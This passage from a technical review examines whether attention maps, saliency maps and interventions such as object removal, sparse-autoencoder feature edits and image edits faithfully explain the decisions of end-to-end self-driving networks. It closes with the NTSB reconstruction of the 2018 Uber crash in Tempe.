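Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an alternative explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had fitted the alternative weights to one text at a time, with the rest of the network fixed, so a trained network might never produce them. When they trained complete networks to imitate the original outputs with different attention, they partly succeeded. But when they inserted both sets of weights into a simpler model, the original ones were more useful, which suggests that they had captured something real about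 the task. On some datasets, a network with equal weights for every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so attention can't explain much of the performance there.

Kim and Canny got a similar result for driving, although they didn't present it that way. They trained their network three times, each with a different strength of a penalty that spreads attention over more of the image. The resulting maps differ visibly, but on recordings from the company Comma.ai the average steering errors were 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees, compared with 2.58 degrees for the same network without attention. Accurate steering therefore doesn't require any particular attention map, or any attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the networks were trained separately and may rely on different parts of the image.

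Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as those parameters are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular variant, guided backpropagation, stayed much the same, apparently because they mostly traced edges in the image. The researchers also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, with similar results. Failing these checks is strong evidence against a method, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, since a map can depend on the learned parameters and still highlight the wrong object.

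An attention map reflects what the network learned up to the attention step, but not how later layers use the result. In Kim and Canny's network, the final layers that compute the steering come after the attention weights. If an engineer filled those layers with random numbers and replayed a recorded drive, the steering would become nonsense but the attention map would stay exactly the same.

### What happens when the bright regions disappear?

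Kim and Canny knew that attention can highlight things that turn out not to matter. They compared it to peripheral vision. The network may give weight to trees and bushes where road signs are common, and later layers then establish that no sign is there. Kim and Canny therefore added a test of which bright regions of the attention map affect the steering.

The test first draws 500 random points from the attention map, with more points where the weights are larger. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points, including points from neighbouring frames, and draws an outline around each group. The test then blacks out the pixels in one outlined region at a time and reruns the network. If the steering prediction gets worse, the region stays on the map. Otherwise the test discards it as spurious.

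In the Comma.ai recordings, 62% of the bright regions were spurious, compared with 58% in recordings from a Hyundai research centre. By this test, a person who took every bright region as a cause would have been wrong about most of them.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general result. The paper doesn't state how large a change in the prediction counts as an effect, and a stricter threshold would classify more regions as spurious. The test can also reject regions that the network uses. If either lane line is enough for steering, blacking out just one changes nothing, so the test rejects both. Because the test measures loss of accuracy, it can also miss harmful influences. If a shadow wrongly pulls the steering to the left, blacking it out improves the prediction, so the test would classify the shadow as spurious, even though it is what an investigator would most want to find.

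The test can also err in the other direction, because the black shape itself might change the steering. Blacking out random regions of the same size would have shown how often this happens. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the remaining 38% and 42% of regions are better than chance, much as it is for NEAT's agreement figure.

The test also never blacks out regions that are dark in the attention map, so it can remove false causes from the map but can't find causes that the map missed. It covers only steering, mostly on motorways in daylight, and leaves out frames in which the car was nearly stationary, so it provides no evidence about braking for a pedestrian.

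### Changing the scene instead of the image

A top-down drawing is easier to edit than a photograph because an engineer can delete a vehicle without leaving a black patch. Kim and Bansal used this to create counterfactual scenes, which differ from the original in one respect. In one example, the network's attention moved from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign when they removed the vehicles. In another, it moved from red traffic lights to the vehicles ahead when they turned the lights green.

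These changes make sense, because a driver who no longer has to stop for a red light needs to watch the car in front. They are also better evidence than a single map, since a network that always highlighted stop signs would not behave this way. They show that attention depends on the scene, but they don't show that the plan depends on attention. To show that, Kim and Bansal would also have had to compare the planned paths, for example by removing a vehicle with a large weight and then one with a small weight. The paper also gives examples rather than rates, so it isn't clear how often the attention moves to something sensible.

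In other scenes, the map showed little attention on things that should have mattered, such as the lanes with oncoming traffic at some junctions. Kim and Bansal suggest that the planner may have failed to take account of those lanes, which would be dangerous, or that it may have used them without the attention map showing it. The second explanation is quite possible for the lanes themselves, because the planner receives the road layout separately. An engineer could add an approaching car to the lane and see whether the planned path changes. If it does, the planner uses information that the map failed to show.

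Kim and Bansal measure how concentrated each map is by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢ ln *a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the weight of cell *i*. It is zero if one cell has all the weight and about 7.8 if all 2,500 cells share it equally. Their maps had much lower entropy than ordinary attention maps, and they describe them as easier to interpret. Low entropy does make a map easier to read, but it can't show that the map is right, because the formula contains nothing about the plan. In the three-patch example, giving the stripes even more weight would lower the entropy and make the map more misleading.

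Attention also depends on the network's other tasks. The original Waymo planner learned to predict the movements of other road users as well as its own path. Kim and Bansal point out that this requires attention to every road user, so the map would not show which ones matter to the plan. When they added the prediction task back, they gave it its own attention layer. Many end-to-end networks share features between prediction and planning, and an attention map from the shared part may highlight a cyclist only because another module has to predict where the cyclist will go.

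### Can another driver use the ranking?

PlanT's test is the most demanding of the early ones, because it takes place in closed-loop driving. It relies on CARLA's rule-based expert, the program that PlanT learned to imitate. This expert brakes because of one vehicle at a time, so it should drive normally if it can see only that vehicle. At each step, Renz and colleagues let PlanT process the scene and pick the vehicle with the most attention. The expert then drives while seeing no other vehicle. The result is a relative score,

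RFDS = 100 · (driving score with one vehicle visible) / (driving score with all vehicles visible).

| How the visible vehicle is chosen | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 29.1 |
| PlanCNN, by removing vehicles | 82.8 |
| PlanT, by attention | 96.8 |

When the expert had information about only the vehicle that received the most attention from PlanT, it drove almost as well as with full information. It scored low when given the nearest vehicle instead, so attention does not simply measure distance. In one scene, two nearby cars were driving away quickly, and PlanT's attention was on a slower car beyond them, which PlanT would have hit if it had not braked. In some failures, a car close behind received the most attention instead of the relevant one.

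PlanT never controls the car in this test, so a score of 96.8 shows that its attention usually identifies the vehicle the expert needs to avoid, but not whether PlanT's own waypoints depend on that vehicle. They could depend on it together with three others, or mainly on the route. Since PlanT learned from the expert, it is reasonable to guess that both respond to the same vehicle. Renz and colleagues could have checked this by comparing PlanT's waypoints before and after deleting every vehicle but the top-ranked one from its input, and again after deleting only the top-ranked one.

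PlanCNN, a planner that receives the same objects as an image, has no attention weights, so Renz and colleagues removed one vehicle at a time from its input and ranked the vehicles by how far the waypoints moved. This measures each vehicle's influence directly. If PlanCNN was reacting to vehicles that the expert ignores, a faithful ranking would place those vehicles at the top and receive a low score. The test therefore can't distinguish a poor explanation from an accurate explanation of a planner that relies on the wrong things. The accurate explanation would be more valuable for a safety audit, despite its low score.

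### Training attention to look right

If attention maps are hard to interpret, one option is to train them to resemble what people expect. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, a network that outputs steering and acceleration from three cameras. For each training image, they used the simulator's labels to make a mask of everything they considered relevant to driving: vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders, up to a distance of 20 or 40 metres. They then trained the network with the combined loss

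*L* = *L*(action) + λ · Σ *M*ⱼ log(*M*ⱼ / *A*ⱼ),

where *M*ⱼ is the mask's value for image patch *j*, scaled so that all the values add up to 1, and *A*ⱼ is the attention that the patch receives. The second term is zero when the two match. Their choice of λ = 10 gives the match a large role in training. *A*ⱼ is an average over the four heads of the last layer and over all the vectors that attend to the patch.

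The extra training does make the maps look better. In one scene, a pedestrian steps into the road and CIL++ brakes correctly with or without the extra training, but the training turns an unintelligible attention map into one where the relevant objects stand out clearly. Porres and colleagues also report better driving in CARLA. The table gives the percentage of routes that the car finished in weather that the training data didn't include. For the networks trained on 14 hours of data, the town was also new.

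| Version of CIL++ | 14 hours of training data | 55 hours of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.3 | 70.0 |
| Mask as an extra input | 42.0 | – |
| Image multiplied by the mask | 66.0 | – |
| Attention trained to match the mask | 79.3 | 73.3 |
| The same with errors added to the masks | 71.3 | – |

The gain is large with little data, even allowing for a spread of 8 to 13 points between repeated tests. With 55 hours of data, only about two more drives out of 60 finished their routes, but the driving score, which also counts violations, rose from 36.5 to 58.2.

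Neither result shows that the maps are faithful. Training rewarded maps that matched the mask, so a match isn't evidence that the network's decisions depend on the highlighted objects. The mask is also the same whatever the car decides. If a pedestrian and a red light are both within range, the mask includes both, whether the car is stopping for one, both or neither. A network that matched the masks perfectly would produce a map of relevant types of object, which is closer to a semantic segmentation than to an explanation of one decision.

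An object's share of the attention in such a map mostly reflects its size. If the mask weights 40 patches equally, a pedestrian who fills two of them should receive 5% of the attention, and a lorry that fills 20 should receive half. If the car brakes for the pedestrian, an accurate explanation of the decision would have to give her more weight than the lorry.

The attention map of CIL++ may not show what caused a decision. After the last attention layer, the network averages the vectors of all patches with equal weight and computes the controls from the result. In a standard transformer, each vector also bypasses the attention step unchanged, so a patch that is dark on the map can still affect the output. Every patch vector also contains the car's speed and the navigation command. If the network brakes only because the car was already slowing down, that information could reach the controls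 through the bright patches on a pedestrian, and the map would look correct even though the pedestrian didn't cause the braking.

Another possible explanation for the better driving is that the attention loss improved the network's features, as map training did for AIM, the simpler network in the NEAT experiments. To match the masks, the network has to learn where vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings are, so the loss works as an auxiliary perception task. Training an otherwise identical network to predict the masks through a side output, with no loss on its attention, would test this. If that network drove equally well, matching attention to the masks would not be the reason for the gain.

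The version that multiplies the image by the mask supports a stronger claim. Pixels outside the mask are black before they reach the network, so they can affect the plan only through the shape of the mask, which a separate network predicts while the car drives. The mask doesn't show which object inside it mattered, however. The network with trained attention finished 13 percentage points more of the routes. Errors in the predicted masks may have hurt the masked version, or the network with trained attention may have benefited from parts of the image that its own attention map leaves dark.

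### Tests on more recent networks

Recent work uses more metrics for explanation quality, but many of these metrics still measure plausibility. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a camera-based network to use more varied and localised features. They evaluated its saliency maps by their overlap with labelled objects and by the correlation between the amount of saliency and the control signals. They report that interpretability improved and that the improvement was associated with fewer traffic violations.

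Overlap has the same limitation as a match with a mask, because it compares the map with what people consider relevant. The correlation involves the network's decisions, so it comes closer to a test of faithfulness. But saliency on vehicles and braking could both increase in dense traffic, and they would then be correlated even if the network brakes because of the car's falling speed. Removing a vehicle from the image while keeping the speed reading unchanged would test whether the vehicle affects the braking. CADET, by Guo and colleagues, measures the influence of road users by removing them.

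Their network computes its controls twice, once from predicted waypoints and once directly, then blends the two, giving the direct controls more weight in turns. An attention map from the direct branch therefore covers only a varying share of the final decision, and the map doesn't show how large that share is.

Planners that compute attention specifically for the plan, such as the one by Que and colleagues, remove one obstacle, but their attention weights can still be hard to interpret. In that planner, much of the attention went to a placeholder unconnected to any image. The placeholder might let the network ignore the images when it needs nothing from them, or its vector might carry a learned default that affects every plan, and the weight would be the same either way.

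Vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce a driving plan, make the problem harder. Many of them generate the plan one piece at a time, and each new piece can draw on the earlier ones. The first waypoint may depend heavily on a pedestrian, while most of the attention for the fourth goes to the first three. A map for the fourth waypoint would then show almost no attention on the pedestrian, although she determined the whole plan. Published tests of whether these models' attention maps are faithful appear to be scarce.

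As a basic test of any of these networks, an engineer could rank the image regions by attention, remove the highest-ranked ones, and measure how far the plan moves. The engineer would then repeat this with randomly chosen regions of the same size, and with regions ranked by their distance from the planned path. If removing regions by attention moved the plan no further than removing them by distance, the attention map would add nothing to what a person could guess without seeing inside the network.

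## What do interventions on the network reveal that the displays do not?

Removing part of the input and measuring how much the plan changes can reveal causes of the plan that appear in neither a bird's-eye-view map nor an attention map. Such interventions matter most when a network has learned to respond to the wrong thing, because both maps may then look normal.

### The brake light on the dashboard

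Causal confusion occurs when a network treats something that merely accompanies the actions of the expert it imitates as the cause of those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive by imitating the same recordings. One receives camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

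A hypothetical example shows why a test on recordings doesn't catch the error. Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 2,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it ends, so it makes 20 errors and is 99% accurate. On the road, the same network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

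The light and the braking go together because of what is happening on the road. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause, which both makes the expert brake and activates the light. An intervention breaks this connection. In the invented recording, the driver brakes in 190 of the 200 frames where the light is on, or 95%. If an engineer switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would still brake only 10% of the time, as in the recording as a whole. In the usual notation,

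*P*(brake | light on) = 0.95, but *P*(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10,

where "do" means that someone set the light and did not merely observe it. Doing the same to the network shows what the network relies on. If its plan changes when only the light changes, it has learned the wrong cause.

De Haan and colleagues trained networks on control tasks and video games, with and without a marker of the expert's previous action. In Pong, the networks with the marker predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when they played. For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and others set in the realistic streets of the game GTA V. Two versions of a network received overhead images, and one of them also received the car's past positions.

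| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The result fits that explanation, but the collision counts vary widely between runs, and the comparison doesn't identify the cue that misled the network. Changing the past positions while keeping the images the same would test this more directly.

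Their remedy also relies on interventions. If the input has *n* separate factors, any subset of them could be the true causes, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. They train one network to work with any subset by randomly hiding factors during training. They then find the right subset by letting the network drive with different ones, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Camera images aren't already divided into factors, so applying this method to driving would first require finding a suitable division.

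### Steering by the target point

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that nearly all the leading CARLA systems of the time were strongly biased towards following the target point, a navigation input that NEAT also receives. Target points lie on the route, so a car that has drifted out of its lane can recover by steering towards the next one, without working out where the lane is. This shortcut helps on the benchmark, but if the next point lies beyond a bend, steering directly at it takes the car across the inside of the bend.

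An accurate BEV map would not reveal that a planner relies on target points as a shortcut. The planner can often match the expert's path by following them, whether or not it uses the road information encoded in the network.

An attention map over the camera images can't show the target point's influence either, because the target point isn't in any image. Attention might expose reliance on the dashboard brake light, which is in the image. But the light is also on when the driver is responding to a pedestrian, and an encoder that mixes patches can carry information about the light into the patch that shows the pedestrian. The map would then be bright on the pedestrian even though the plan depended on the light.

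Moving the target point one metre sideways on a straight road, within the same lane and with the images unchanged, would test whether a planner steers by the point. The planned path should drift if it does, but not if the planner uses the point only to choose turns. Deleting the point would be a poor test, since any network needs it to choose turns.

### CADET: removing one road user at a time

To test cues such as brake lights and target points, an engineer has to suspect them in advance. CADET, an audit method by Guo and colleagues, instead checks every object the planner has detected. It works on a finished planner and requires no additional training.

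The planner receives a set of object queries *Q* and the ego status *e*, and outputs a plan *f*(*Q*, *e*). CADET removes one query *i*, recomputes the plan and measures the change:

*r*ᵢ = ‖ *f*(*Q*, *e*) − *f*(*Q* without *i*, *e*) ‖.

Dividing by the largest change in the frame gives an influence between 0 and 1, *I*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ / max *r*ⱼ. On its own, this can't separate a shortcut from good driving, because a planner should respond strongly to a pedestrian on the crossing. CADET therefore also estimates whether the object could physically matter:

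ρᵢ = *c*ᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ.

Here *c* is the detector's confidence and π is the overlap between the object's expected movement and the car's path. The urgency τ grows as the time to collision shrinks, and is zero for an object that is standing still away from the path. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for people on foot, for instance. The final score is high when an object has a large influence but little physical relevance:

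PCRᵢ = *I*ᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ),

where σ measures how much the influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much that counts. CADET sets the score to zero if ρ is at least 0.6, and flags the object if the score exceeds 0.5. The table shows invented values at the crossing, with ω = 1 and σ = 0.

| Object | Influence | Confidence | Path overlap | Urgency | ρ | Score | Result |
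|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 | Protected |
| Van parked off the road | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.76 | Flagged |
| Parked bicycle | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Ignored |

To test the method where the right answers are known, Guo and colleagues generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a program to stand in for the planner. It braked for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. They compared CADET with simpler criteria, using precision (the share of flagged objects that were real shortcuts), recall (the share of shortcuts that the method flagged) and F1, which combines the two:

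F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Criterion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical estimate alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The result supports combining the two kinds of evidence. We can learn less from it about shortcuts in real networks, because the mailboxes and billboards are isolated objects, mostly well away from the road, and the formula scores such objects highest. F1 fell to 0.61 for a version of the program that relied only weakly on its shortcuts. The brake light, the target point and the car's own speed aren't in the planner's list of objects, so CADET would never remove them.

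### What the SparseDrive audit found

Guo and colleagues then applied CADET to SparseDrive, the planner that represents the scene as vectors for objects and map elements. SparseDrive computes attention in a fused operation that doesn't expose the weights, so they had no attention map to read. They could still measure how far the plan moved without each object and colour the objects accordingly, which gave a heat map on the ground that shows measured effects rather than attention weights.

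The audit covered 4,016 object queries in 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on a relative scale, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005, a ratio of 9.5 when calculated from the unrounded values. This is good evidence that SparseDrive usually responds more to relevant objects, at least in these scenes. But the annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so 81 of them cover only about 40 seconds of driving.

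The paper unfairly compares the most influential irrelevant object in each frame with an average relevant object. Both moved the plan by 0.048 on average, but each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 values will usually be far above their average. For example, if the influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average about 0.021. The measured 0.048 is higher still, so some irrelevant objects may have an unusual influence, but picking the largest value could explain a large part of the gap. A fairer comparison would also use the most influential relevant object in each frame. There were only 64 relevant objects, so at least 17 of the 81 frames had none.

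A comparison between flagged and relevant objects has the same problem, because CADET flags objects partly for their high influence. The 150 flagged objects had a mean influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the relevant ones, and Guo and colleagues call this difference a direct internal signature of causal confusion. CADET also measures influence relative to the frame's maximum, so the most influential object gets a value of 1 even if no object moves the plan by more than a centimetre. If that object is physically irrelevant, CADET flags it.

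Removing all the irrelevant objects together changed the plan by 0.113. Switching off the flagged objects first reduced this change only to 0.104, so they account for little of the planner's total response to irrelevant objects. The rest may come from small effects of many objects, a pattern that Guo and colleagues say would need a separate criterion for groups. Part of it may also be an artefact of removing about 40 objects at once.

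All these figures depend on the physical estimate, because real frames have no ground truth for which objects are irrelevant. The estimate uses the network's own detections. If SparseDrive fails to detect the pedestrian, there is no query to remove, and the audit can find no problem even though the car is driving towards her. If SparseDrive detects her in the wrong place, CADET may classify her as irrelevant and count a correct response as a shortcut.

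The estimate can be wrong even when every detection is right. Suppose the pedestrian is still standing on the kerb, waiting to cross. She isn't moving or in the car's path, so π and τ are both close to zero, and the product stays near zero even with the extra weight for people on foot. A careful driver would slow down for her, but CADET could flag that caution as spurious reliance. Its optional repair, which switches off flagged queries while the car drives, would then remove the caution.

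Guo and colleagues identified another kind of circularity, which arises when the repair is checked by deleting the physically irrelevant objects afterwards and seeing whether the plan stays the same. A repair that switches off every such object gets a perfect score, because there is nothing left to delete. They avoided this problem in the simulated scenes by inserting a new irrelevant object instead. On the real frames they had to use the deletion check, and they describe the resulting stability scores as an upper bound.

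### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

CADET requires a planner that keeps a separate vector for each object. Many planners combine the whole scene in one vector, and its individual numbers are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things, such as a car ahead, a wet road and a left turn. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these influences. It is a small network that rewrites a vector *x* as a sum of learned directions *d*ⱼ,

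*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

and forces most of the strengths *z*ⱼ to be zero. Training minimises the difference between *x* and the sum. If it succeeds, each direction, or feature, may correspond to something a person can name. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean, so researchers look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and choose a label.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this to GTRS, a planner that scores candidate paths and selects the best. They placed the autoencoder directly before GTRS's separate outputs for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other parts of the NAVSIM score. To measure one feature's influence on an output, they replaced the feature's strength with its average over the dataset and recorded how much the output changed.

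Several features that were strongest in scenes with a car ahead affected every output, including the one that predicts whether a path obeys the traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that GTRS has learned a correlation, because a car close ahead often means a junction or a queue at a light. A BEV map could show the car in the right place, and an attention map could be bright on it, without revealing that the car affects the traffic-light prediction.

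This interpretation depends on how the feature is labelled. If most of the cars ahead in the training data were waiting at red lights, the feature might represent a queue at a light and contain information about the light itself. Its influence on the traffic-light output would then be legitimate. Removing the car from the image while leaving the light unchanged could help settle this. The effect on driving also seems small in these tests, since the planner's actual traffic-light score was already 0.999 out of 1.

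Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image from the input to another planner, iPad. The features did not change, and there was no measurable gradient from the output to the rear camera. An engineer who saw the rear image on a display could assume that the planner used it. Such complete independence is unusual for a trained network, so it would be worth checking whether the software passes the rear image to the planner. The same test would be informative for the planner by Que and colleagues, in which some of the attention concentrated on the rear cameras in every scene they inspected.

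### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero. The table gives results on the NAVSIM evaluation data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Avoiding collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on drivable ground | 0.746 | 0.875 |
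| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score, probably because it doesn't reproduce the vector perfectly. Switching off the features raised the score by 0.096 (before rounding) over the planner with the autoencoder, but by only 0.069 over the original planner.

The intervention shows that these features affect which path GTRS selects. It is much weaker evidence that they represented a specific mistake. Motzkus and Bernhard chose one feature because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They don't say what any of the three represents. They also don't report using separate scenes to choose the features, so some of the gain could come from choosing features that happen to suit the evaluation data.

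They also include no control that switches off three other features. Such a control matters because the score varies a lot even when every feature is left on. Five autoencoders of the same type, differing only in size and in the number of features active at once, gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, the highest of which is above the original planner's score.

GTRS may collide less with the features off simply because it chooses slower or shorter paths, as the fall in progress suggests. Jain and colleagues had to consider the same possibility when their rule shortened a planner's paths. One could test this in GTRS by leaving every feature on and penalising fast paths until progress fell to 0.538. If collisions fell as much as they did with the features off, the features would not be needed to explain the improvement.

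### Editing the image

Editing the camera image tests the whole process from pixels to plan. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, using a planner with one front camera and no BEV map. The planner combines the image, the car's past motion and the intended route (left, right or straight) in a single vector, then chooses among 50 candidate paths.

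They first measured how much each input affects the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in this vector. They ran the network on 9,000 images, combining each with three routes and two driving histories, one stopped and one moving steadily. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the route and the driving history, which no heat map over the image could show. These shares depend on the chosen histories, since standing still and driving are very different. They also describe variation in the features, not in the plan.

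An object detector and a vision-language model proposed a fitting edit for each of 1,000 scenes, such as adding a pedestrian where there was a crossing. An image-editing model then made the edit, and the planner ran again on the new image with the same history and route. This yielded 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red and 145 with an added pedestrian. In one example, turning the light red changed the plan from driving straight ahead to a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the planned path.

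These examples show that the planner can respond to a light or a sign in the image, since nothing else in its input changed. But the paper doesn't report how often the edits had the expected effect. It also lists, as a failure of the editing method, a case where a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path. If the edited image was realistic, this was a failure of the planner, which is what an audit is meant to find. Leaving such cases out would make the planner look more responsive than it is.

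Gagvani and colleagues only made changes from a fixed list, so they could test only causes they had thought of. Other methods search for a change that would alter the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, gives the question as how to modify a scene so that the vehicle keeps driving instead of stopping. STEEX, one of the methods it covers, uses an image generator trained in advance and changes the style of the scene while keeping its structure. In general terms, such a search looks for a new description *z*′ of the image that minimises

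*L*(*f*(*G*(*z*′)), go) + λ · ‖*z*′ − *z*‖,

where *G* generates an image from a description, *f* is the driving network, *z* describes the original scene, and *L* is small when the network's decision is to go. The second term keeps the change small.

If the search got the car to drive on by changing only the colour of a parked van, the engineer would have found an unsuspected dependence on that colour. STEEX keeps the structure of the scene, so it isn't suited to testing whether the car would go if the pedestrian were absent. A different search might get the same decision by changing the crossing stripes instead, so a successful edit shows that a change is sufficient, not that it is the only cause.

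### Steering with a feature

Gagvani and colleagues also intervened inside the planner using feature steering, which means raising one feature at a time and recomputing the plan. Raising the strongest braking feature increased average braking by 0.715 standard deviations, and in nearly every scene a larger increase in the feature produced more braking. Yet this feature belongs to a group whose typical scenes show fast driving straight ahead, so a person who named it from those scenes would probably not have guessed that it makes the car brake.

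Knowing when a feature is active is not enough to know what it does to the plan. For 270 features, the researchers compared the effects of steering with correlations in ordinary scenes. The correlation predicted the direction of the steering effect on sideways movement for 59.7% of features, but on the curvature of the path for only 40.3%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the lower figure to curvature being numerically sensitive.

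The effects of editing the image were also only weakly related to the effects of changing features by hand. If adding a pedestrian strengthens a feature, and the planner brakes because of that feature, raising the feature by hand should increase braking. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.172, or about 3% of the variation. Some features may represent the pedestrian without affecting braking, while others may affect it only in combination with other features.

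### When the intervention itself misleads

An intervention can change more than the engineer intended. In one of the failed edits that Gagvani and colleagues show, the image model added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the plan had changed, any of these could have been the cause. Using the same image model to add an equally large object that shouldn't affect driving would show how much the editing alone changes the plan.

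Changes inside the network have the same problem, but it isn't visible in a picture. CADET removes an object from SparseDrive by setting its vector to zero, so the planner still receives 50 vectors. If the object had really been absent, the next most confident detection would have taken its place. The planner may never have seen a vector of zeros in training, so part of the change in the plan may come from the unfamiliar input. Feature steering can also push features outside their normal range, because Gagvani and colleagues raised each feature in the 64 scenes where it was already strongest.

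Repeating the test in different ways can expose such artefacts. In separate tests, an engineer could replace the pedestrian's vector with zeros, an average vector or the vector of a harmless object, or erase her from the image. If the plan changes similarly each time, she is probably the cause. If only the zeros have an effect, the replacement method probably caused the change.

The interventions on SparseDrive, GTRS, iPad and the single-camera planner all used recordings or separate frames, so they measured changes in a plan, not in what would happen on the road. CADET even cleared SparseDrive's memory of earlier frames before each test. A small change in one plan might disappear or grow when the network plans again half a second later.

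Removing one thing at a time can also miss causes when any one of them is enough to produce the output. In Kim and Canny's test, for example, blacking out only one of two lane lines may have little effect if the network can steer by the other. Removing several things together would correct this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifty objects form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

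## How far can these outputs support a safety audit?

A safety audit uses evidence to support claims that people act on, such as that a car is safe enough for public roads or that a particular part of its software failed in a crash. Investigators have used records of what a driving system detected to support such claims. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's log to reconstruct how the driving system had classified her and what path it had predicted for her.

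### What the log showed in Tempe

The vehicle, a modified Volvo, had a modular driving system that tracked objects with lidar, radar and cameras and planned around them. The woman was crossing a street-lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
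|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
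| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Alarm and plan for a gradual slowdown |

The log was informative because the planner worked from these entries. The planner changed the car's motion for an object only if the object's predicted path crossed the car's. The system predicted this path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle in a lane would normally have the goal of continuing along it. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

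Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It kept reclassifying the woman, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 20 metres per second and was 74 metres from the point of collision. A steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time, and the system could brake at up to 7 m/s². But the system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when stopping required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then withheld braking for a second, because Uber had designed it to do so out of concern about false alarms. Its design also ruled out maximum braking when that would only reduce the severity of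 a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Even in this modular system, a display of detected objects would have shown an object on the road for more than five seconds without explaining the crash. The failure becomes clear only from the predicted paths, the rule about earlier positions and the limits on braking. The log also covered only the driving system. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show, and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate.

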